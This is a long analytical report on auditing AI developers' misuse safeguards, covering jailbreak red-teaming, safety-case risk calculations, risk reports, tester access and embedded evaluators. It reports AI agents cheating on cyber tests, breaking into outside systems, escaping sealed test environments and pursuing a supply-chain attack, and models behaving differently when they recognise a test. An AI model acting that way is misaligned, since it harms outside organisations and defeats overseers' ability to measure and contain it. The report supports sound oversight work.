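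These experiments measured deception and other misaligned behaviour, so they don't show that models refuse harmful requests more often when they recognise a test. Models plausibly do, but they might instead refuse less often, since a model that concludes no real person is involved may have less reason to refuse. The interventions are also imprecise, because deleting part of a model's reasoning or suppressing some of its activations could change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing.

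Measurements of models' awareness of being tested vary too much to be used to correct test results. The GPT-5.5 card reports that Apollo found at least moderate signs of awareness in the reasoning of 22.1% of samples. The GPT-5.6 card gives 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests or the GPT-5.5 checkpoints must have differed between the two cards. Apollo cautions that Sol's lower figure could mean that it was less aware or that its awareness was harder to see. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which makes low figures even harder to interpret.

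An auditor can still work out how much recognition could distort a refusal rate. If the model recognises a share a of the test prompts, refusing s of those and r of the rest, the measured rate is

R = a × s + (1 − a) × r

In the worst case, the model refuses every prompt that it recognises as a test, so s is 1 and r = (R − a)/(1 − a). Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks. If it recognised 41.1% of those as tests, its refusal rate on the rest could be as low as 85.6%, in which case failures would be about 70% more common than the published rate implies. But the share for jailbreak prompts could be quite different, and Apollo's figure may not include cases where the model recognised a test without saying so.

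A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is less of a problem for red-teaming on the actual product. The model responds to the text and files it receives, so an attacker who sends a tester's exact prompt to the same system should get similar results. Recognition misleads auditors when the test contains clues that real use would not. In April 2026, AISI described an agent in its sandbox (an isolated computer environment for testing) that identified the Institute by name despite precautions and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. Long agentic jailbreak tests in such an environment could give unrepresentative results.

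An auditor with ordinary access could directly test whether a model's refusal rate changes when harmful requests look like a test. They would write pairs of requests that differ only in that respect, assign the versions at random and compare the refusal rates. It would take about 435 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 90%. White-box access could then help explain a difference, or help check whether the model had recognized both versions as tests.

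### Testing again after release

OpenAI now continues some testing after launch. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It said it would keep running automated attacks throughout deployment and that outside assessment would also continue. Continuous testing by the developer can catch a weakness within days, but outsiders learn about the weakness only if the developer publishes the results.

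OpenAI also forecasts how a new model will behave in ordinary use. It takes past conversations with the old model, has the new one rewrite the final reply and counts how many replies break the rules. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with its real traffic. The median error across categories was a factor of 1.2. The forecasts cover the model without its other safeguards, and ordinary conversations contain few skilled attacks, so the method is better at detecting general drift in behavior than at estimating the risk from jailbreaks.

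The forecasts are not always comparable from one card to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 estimated that 56 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment rules, and the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the same method, it found no significant difference in harassment. OpenAI had changed its method so much between the two cards that it could not check the earlier forecasts. An auditor who wants to rerun an old model for comparison needs access to it after the developer has replaced it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep this access so that others can replicate their results.

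They also suggest that black-box access and basic information may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability calls for deeper access. That is a reasonable rule for testing what a model can do, but a small update to the model could come with an entirely new classifier. For safeguards, the developer and the auditor could agree in advance which changes would call for new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
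|---|---|
| Higher score needed for blocking | Recall, recalculated from stored scores |
| Retrained classifier or monitor | Old jailbreaks and close variations, then new attacks |
| New model weights | Refusals, and all the layers together |
| New tools, product or access tier | Attacks through whatever the change has opened up |
| Newly published attack method | The new method, even if the stack is unchanged |

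The developer could make the first of these checks within an hour. Skilled attackers would need to test a retrained classifier or a new model again, but a company that updates its models every few weeks can't wait months for each audit. It could release minor updates after automated tests and bring in outside experts at fixed intervals, as long as it can quickly restore the previous version if they find something serious. GPT-5.5 would have needed a new test on the day of its release, because OpenAI had changed the safeguards after UK AISI broke them.

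## Reviewing the developer's argument that safeguards suffice

Outside teams can read the developer's case for releasing a new version of a product, even though they can't attack every version themselves. In a document review, the developer shares its internal report on the safeguards, often including passages withheld from the public. The reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the report's conclusion, and may do so without ever prompting the model.

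The developer's argument is easiest to check when it takes the form of a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't give serious help with causing harm even without safeguards. If the model could, the developer needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards.

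### The five steps, tried on ChatGPT agent

The AI Security Institute recommends five steps to developers who want to show that their safeguards are sufficient. A reviewer can use the steps as a checklist, for example when reviewing OpenAI's public system card for ChatGPT agent.

In step one, the developer states what the safeguards must prevent, and the reviewer checks whether any test result could show that the safeguards fail to prevent it. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't say how much risk would be too much. Its threat model is easier to test because OpenAI names the attackers and assumes they need help for weeks or months.

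In the second step, the reviewer checks that the list of safeguards covers every route to harm in the threat model. OpenAI's threat model includes experts, who may need only one or two answers. Bans do little against an expert who gets those answers before a human looks at the account, so the reviewer would ask which other safeguards would stop them.

In step three, the developer documents its evidence. The Institute accepts red-teaming, tests on existing data sets and automated attacks, and wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence. The reviewer has to match each result to the requirement it supports. For example, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent gave safe responses 98.7% to 99.6% of the time when testers added known jailbreaks to requests about crime, violence, hate and sexual content. Those scores are weak evidence of how well the biological safeguards resist new attacks, and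 UK AISI found seven universal attacks on those safeguards before launch.

Step four is a plan for regular reassessment. The reviewer checks that the plan names who will retest the safeguards and includes a schedule, a deadline for repairs, and a test result that would make the developer restrict the product.

In step five, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards suffice, and the reviewer checks whether that conclusion follows. The Institute suggests that the developer also show the justification to relevant outsiders for criticism and perhaps publish a redacted version. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published much of the evidence, including refusal rates, the filters' error rates and the number of universal attacks. It did not publish a calculation of the level of risk from these figures, so a reader could accept all of them and still reject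 the conclusion.

### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at UK AISI, show how a hypothetical developer could make that calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer wants to show that its assistant does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a threshold, T. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

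Threat experts first write a set of requests that covers what a malicious user would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has gotten answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how helpful it is compared with an unprotected model's answer. The developer then combines the testers' curves into one and extrapolates it beyond the length of the test.

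Testers keep their accounts during this test, because constant bans would leave them less time to attack and make the results erratic. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, with identity checks in place, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try. For example, if regaining access takes three days and an attack triggers four bans, the developer adds twelve days to the score.

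The test also has to adjust how often the developer patches its safeguards. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. In that time, a red-teamer with a fresh jailbreak could use it to get answers to the whole list of requests, whereas a novice in the middle of a project could use only a few answers. During the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

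The uplift model turns effort into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after spending time t. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer estimates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T. To find p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, the developer takes the curve for an unprotected one and shifts it:

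p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a project takes 100 requests (r = 100) at five a day (Q = 5). With an unprotected model, the novice reaches a certain chance of success on day 20. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days (E(100) = 40), the novice reaches the same chance on day 60. Under these assumptions, safeguards reduce risk only because some people give up between day 20 and day 60.

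After release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, and the developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if it forecasts that the risk will exceed the threshold T. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because projects already under way needed time to finish.

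### Why repair time can matter more than initial strength

A simplified calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, shows what drives such an estimate. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse an assistant, 5% of them persist long enough to get past its safeguards, and the developer bans 80% of those in time. That leaves 10 people. If the assistant raises each one's chance of causing a disaster by 0.5 percentage points, the expected number of disasters it adds is

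1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.05 per year

or one in 20 years. Now suppose someone posts a working attack online and the developer takes 30 days to stop it. About 83 of the year's 1,000 people start in that month. They no longer need persistence, because they can copy the attack, and they set off few of the flags that come with trial and error. If half of them use it without getting banned, the month adds

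83 × 0.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.21

That is four times the figure for a whole year without a leak. If T were 0.1 disasters a year, the product would pass without a public attack but fail badly with this one. It could stay under the threshold only if public attacks worked for no more than about seven days a year in total. A reviewer can compare that limit with the developer's repair records.

Making the safeguards twice as hard to outlast, so that only 2.5% of people persist, would prevent 0.025 disasters a year. Cutting the repair time from 30 days to 15 would prevent about 0.10. But stronger safeguards might also make a public attack less likely, and that benefit could be as large as the gain from faster repairs. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often attacks become public and how long they last, measured from when the attack appears, which may be well before the developer hears of it.

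The 0.21 is calculated as if everyone who starts in that month got the full benefit of the attack. This makes it too high for people with long projects, who would lose the model's help when the developer fixed the safeguards. But it also leaves out people who started earlier and could use the attack. Some people might collect all their answers in a weekend. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices gain nothing from asking more questions per day than planned. If that is wrong, a month is too long to wait before fixing the safeguards.

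Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent and that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, though publicity could easily attract more. They concede that some of the assumptions in their uplift model are false, but think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. They leave open how to handle harms that need only a few requests or develop within days, which a repair would come too late to prevent.

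### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", without giving a number. It applied this rating both to the risk its models add to the risk from rival products and to the total risk if every developer worked as Anthropic does.

Anthropic, like Clymer and colleagues, reasons that novices would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search and that leaves the model's abilities intact. In an earlier report, it expected such jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Ignoring the "or less", that is 36 to 73 days a year, which would add 0.25 to 0.5 disasters a year in the invented example. Someone with an eight-week project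 would have a working jailbreak on six to eleven days, which may be enough for dozens of questions. Anthropic expected the jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, which would lower the risk.

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak, which was better than the forecast. But nine months is a short record. If such jailbreaks appear at random, nine months without one is compatible with a rate of up to about four a year, by the rule for clean trials given earlier.

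The record also depends on whether Anthropic would have noticed a jailbreak. In May 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring, in which slower and more powerful classifiers search traffic for jailbreaks, as one of its safeguards. By February it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough. It then relied mainly on its bug bounty, other outside red-teaming, and contractors who watch forums and black markets. The contractors found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may have failed to get in.

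Red-teamers and bounty hunters did find jailbreaks privately. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but the repairs took longer than it had hoped. It doesn't say how long, although the invented example depends heavily on the repair time. It also says that many of these jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may fix others that nobody has reported. The overlap also makes an attacker more likely to find the weakness while the repair is under way.

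Anthropic lists seven other ways that someone could get persistent help and considers them less likely:

| Route | Anthropic's reason for thinking it unlikely | What a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a private jailbreak | Extensive testing finds few, and most seem to make answers much worse | The model's test scores under each jailbreak |
| Buying one | The seller must keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer risks detection | Black-market prices |
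| Using an account exempt from the classifiers | Vetting, and monitoring for misuse and leaked keys | The number of exempt users, and past breaches |
| Stealing the weights, or using a stolen copy (two routes) | Security, and a chance to shut down a widely shared copy | The results of security tests |
| Asking only harmless-looking questions | The classifiers' design limits this | Tests of whole projects, not single questions |
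| One that Anthropic redacted | Redacted | The full text |

Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. That exceeds the budget of the novice Clymer and colleagues describe, so the novice probably couldn't outbid Anthropic, though a well-funded group could. The exempt accounts deserve more attention, because a person who steals one doesn't need a jailbreak, and one life sciences company can have up to 10,000 of them.

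In August 2026 Anthropic changed its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody could spot misuse without going back to the raw conversations. Anthropic later had a model search them. Staff then read all 62 high-risk transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate red-teaming, and 30 of those from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

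The February report described regular tests to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same prompts on Anthropic's own service and on two cloud platforms. It left the contractor platforms out of the risk assessment, so even a reviewer who read all the redacted text would probably have missed the gap. To find it, the reviewer would have needed a list of every way people can access a model, drawn from billing or network records rather than from the people writing the report.

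The Next Web also reports that a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, but it had been open for several weeks. A reviewer who looked only at response times would have missed how long it was open.

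### What outside reviewers disputed

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on sabotage by AI models and the automation of research. These reviews don't cover misuse safeguards, but they show what a reviewer with access to internal documents can do. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

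METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, assesses separately whether the report gives adequate information and whether its analysis is rigorous. In the March version, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

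A reviewer of misuse safeguards would learn much less from a few weeks without a disaster. In the invented example, the assistant adds 0.05 disasters a year. If the true figure were ten times higher, there would still be a 96% chance of no disaster in the first month. The developer also has to make its case before release, when no such record exists.

METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how people used its model, that the risk was very low. METR (2026) replied that the survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.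 It accepted "very low" because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found Anthropic's support for the conclusion inadequate.

METR's reviewers rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. A reviewer of misuse safeguards would need independent evidence, such as its own red-team exercise, to do the same.

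### Guesses, threat models and redactions

The obvious complaint about quantified safety cases is that many of the numbers are guesses. Clymer and colleagues' outline relies on expert assessment alone for four claims: that the test requests are representative, that the uplift model's assumptions are cautious, that its inputs are cautious, and that the jailbreak simulation's assumptions are cautious. Errors also multiply. Suppose the persistence rate, the share who escape a ban and the added chance of success in the invented example could each be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the result of 0.05 could be anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.34.

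The added chance of success is the hardest of these to measure. Anthropic gave people two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored an average of 63%, while those with only the internet scored 25%, but everyone made critical errors. A score on a written plan can't be converted into a probability that the plan would work, and Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI analyzed AI companies' biological tests and found that outsiders can clearly interpret only the benchmarks, which are automatically graded question sets. For the other tests, the companies publish too little to show what a result means.

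Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They warn developers against making every input extremely cautious, because the model would raise constant false alarms. The example partly supports them: its total is unreliable, but it shows the reviewer that repair times need checking before anyone argues about whether 5% or 4% of people persist.

The developer's choice of threat model is harder to correct for. Anthropic admits it can't be confident that novices need sustained help, since someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. It says its classifiers would still reduce the risk in that case, but that it has less confidence in them. The developer also decides which capabilities call for safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help"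 the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reviewer who applies only the current wording would miss that the models might have met the old threshold. Reviewers can limit this problem by writing down the threats and an acceptable level of risk before reading the developer's report.

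Redaction creates a different problem for public readers, who can't tell whether the missing text supports or undermines the conclusion. In the February report, Anthropic redacted an appendix, a section on its safeguards and one of the eight routes to misuse. It has an obvious reason to hide descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, but readers have to trust that this is what it redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside four developers, addresses this in one sentence, stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

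Anthropic tried a simpler check in August 2026, giving Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asking whether the draft risk report left out or redacted too much. The Next Web reports that the model objected to the complete removal of an incident it considered among the most informative about model alignment, and suggested publishing an abstracted version. Anthropic called its criticisms fair but published the report without that change. A company's own model can't replace an outside reviewer, but its objections would give one a good starting point. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so. Under an arrangement announced in October, METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they hide, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado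 para auditar sus propios* (2026).

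## Who gets access, on what terms, and how independent they are

METR could dispute the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic had agreed to show it internal documents. In most of the audits described so far, the developer chose the testers, set the deadline and decided what to tell them. These terms affect how much readers can trust an audit that finds no problems.

### What outside testers have received

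In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared how eight companies used outside testers. It relied largely on the companies' answers to a survey. It found no mention of outside safety testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. For the other five companies, it recorded the following:

| Company | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access to the model | Publication by testers |
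|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not given | Early snapshots | After company review, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Free for tests of the released model; needs approval for earlier tests |
| Google DeepMind | 3 to 5 weeks | Model with filters off | Google's own staff write the reports |
| xAI | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | After company review, with possible redactions |
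| Z.ai | Not given | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Free after release |

xAI's answer is hard to reconcile with the study of access that Charnock and colleagues published two months later. They wrote that no leading company appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days, and five weeks is 25. But they worked from public information, and xAI didn't name its testers, so a longer test could have taken place without leaving a public trace.

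Charnock and colleagues think that a team with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. It has to rely on existing tools because it has no time to build tests for the model or repeat those that failed. But during longer tests, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the released version.

The survey's measure of depth is misleading for an audit of safeguards. A model without refusals or filters shows what an attacker could gain, but testers also need the protected version and information about how the protections work. OpenAI's answer doesn't mention the policy text and monitor reasoning that the company gave UK AISI that same summer. What the testers looked for also matters. The Institute lists two outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo Research, and both looked for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Of the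 nine outside groups listed for GPT-5, at least four tested safeguards or tried to jailbreak the model.

Charnock and colleagues believe companies could already offer AL2, the level that includes classifier responses and fine-tuning, without serious security risks. They found no company that appeared to have given testers more information about training data than the lowest level includes.

### UK AISI's access in autumn 2026

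Government testers also depend on the developers' consent. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting UK AISI test it, although American bodies had received access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), this was the first Anthropic model released without the institute taking part in pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

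Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold the models they launched on 22 September from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was existing policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier in September, so the policy can't have excluded UK AISI from every American model.

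In October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

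UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If the institute doesn't test a release, the public may lose the best available evidence about that release's safeguards. Its American counterpart, CAISI, could do similar work, and in 2026 it made new voluntary testing agreements with developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models, but that nobody yet knew what standards CAISI would apply.

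### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been proven comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code also bars signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which would help an auditor keep a test set private.

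The code covers safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring evaluators to assess how well they work, including under adversarial pressure. It is less clear whether the code requires companies to give deep access. Its examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest protections, but a company only has to provide what is "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues interpret the minimum as AL1, their black-box level, which lets a company withhold the weights and classifiers.

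California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures it takes against them, so the law covers safeguards. But it doesn't require the developer to hire such assessors or give them any particular access. An auditor can still use the published description to check whether a company does what it promised.

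The Carnegie report says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois, where the bill is SB 315. The 2025 text of a second California bill, AB 1405, would have auditors enrol with a state agency. Enrolment might help the public identify unqualified or dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't give auditors access to companies.

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the accord doesn't specify how evaluators should work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026). OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessment of its "safety controls", which would include safeguards against misuse, but the accord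 gives auditors no right to see those safeguards.

Investigators can sometimes force a company to hand over documents that it would refuse to show an auditor. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into AI companies, and ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over its safety practices. Such investigations usually come after something has gone wrong, and lawyers looking for evidence of misconduct may have no reason to measure a classifier's recall.

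### Giving access without giving the system away

An auditor who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learns how to get past the protections, which would be valuable knowledge to an attacker. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues also consider that an evaluator might misuse a helpful-only model, or that one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

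A developer can reduce these risks by letting auditors work through a controlled interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor receives only the signals needed for an agreed test, such as classifier scores. Auditors can do more sensitive work in a locked room on the developer's premises, with escorts and no wireless connection to outside devices. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file opened. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, could allow deeper analysis, but they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

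These precautions protect the weights better than they protect ideas. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If the interface lets out at most 100 megabytes a day, a full copy would take

200,000 MB / 100 MB per day = 2,000 days

or more than five years. A policy document or a working jailbreak may be only a few pages long, so an auditor could copy it in seconds or simply remember it. For this kind of information, a developer has to rely on screening, confidentiality agreements and its choice of auditor.

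Some protections also make the audit worse. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, outside evaluations run on settings that prevent the company from storing their content, so it can't study the auditors' prompts afterwards. But the company also can't review those prompts if it suspects that a tester misused the model, and it can't fix the weaknesses until the testers share their attacks. According to The Indian Express, the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction would reduce leaks, but it would also leave fewer people able to compare safeguards across companies.

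Arranging these audits takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person at each developer and common standards, so that each audit doesn't begin with a new negotiation.

### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and had then entered the real systems of outside organisations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the production ChatGPT set-up.

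Safeguard auditors deliberately work with less protected models, and outside testers have had accidents. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. It also changed the security of its evaluations and described the remaining work.

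The danger arises mostly in tests where the model can take actions. If a model without refusals answers questions about viruses in a chat window, the auditor has to store the answers safely, but the model can't act on them. Once the model has tools and a network connection, the auditor needs containment that holds even if the model tries to escape. This is a real possibility, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

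Spreading unprotected models among more auditors increases the number of environments that could fail. If each test had a 1% chance of a containment failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tests would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

A few well-run facilities could keep the risk per test lower than many small teams could. But the public would then depend on fewer groups, each with its own habits and blind spots. Developers could partly address this by letting many teams attack the fully protected product and giving unprotected agents only to testers with proven containment.

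### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". An evaluator with that kind of access could check things that can't be tested by prompting a model, such as how quickly staff review flagged accounts, or whether every service that offers a model also runs its classifiers.

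Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic includes safeguard testing in the work and says that embedded evaluators should be able to watch training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. It acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Anthropic also plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* (2026).

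OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour, for six people over four months | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold some information |
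| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); later, a test of monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run only; scope of the monitoring test not settled |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
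| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs with tools for reading a model's internals | Internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of these assignments covers misuse by customers. OpenAI says the first assessments concern alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. METR's planned test of monitoring is the most relevant, and some of its methods might carry over, but monitoring OpenAI's agents is a different problem from recognising a novice who asks about pathogens. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

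Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

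Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is the harshest account of the agreements. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but one of the article's main points comes from a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

The agreements allow much more work than earlier visits did. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 person-days. Six people from Apollo will have about 500 person-days over four months. The METR and Redwood researchers had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

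Longer stays also carry risks. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The setting may also affect the model. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator testing refusals should include some requests that don't appear to come from inside the company.

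### Payment, publication and control of the scope

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers published an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. The signatories, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026), ask that evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, not do other significant business with them, and not accept payment that depends on their findings, though the letter doesn't rule out ordinary fees.

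Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. Other business could matter more than the audit fee. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million from an audit and $100 million a year from other work with the same developer. If a harsh report has a 10% chance of ending that other work, its expected cost to the evaluator in the first year is $10 million, twice the fee.

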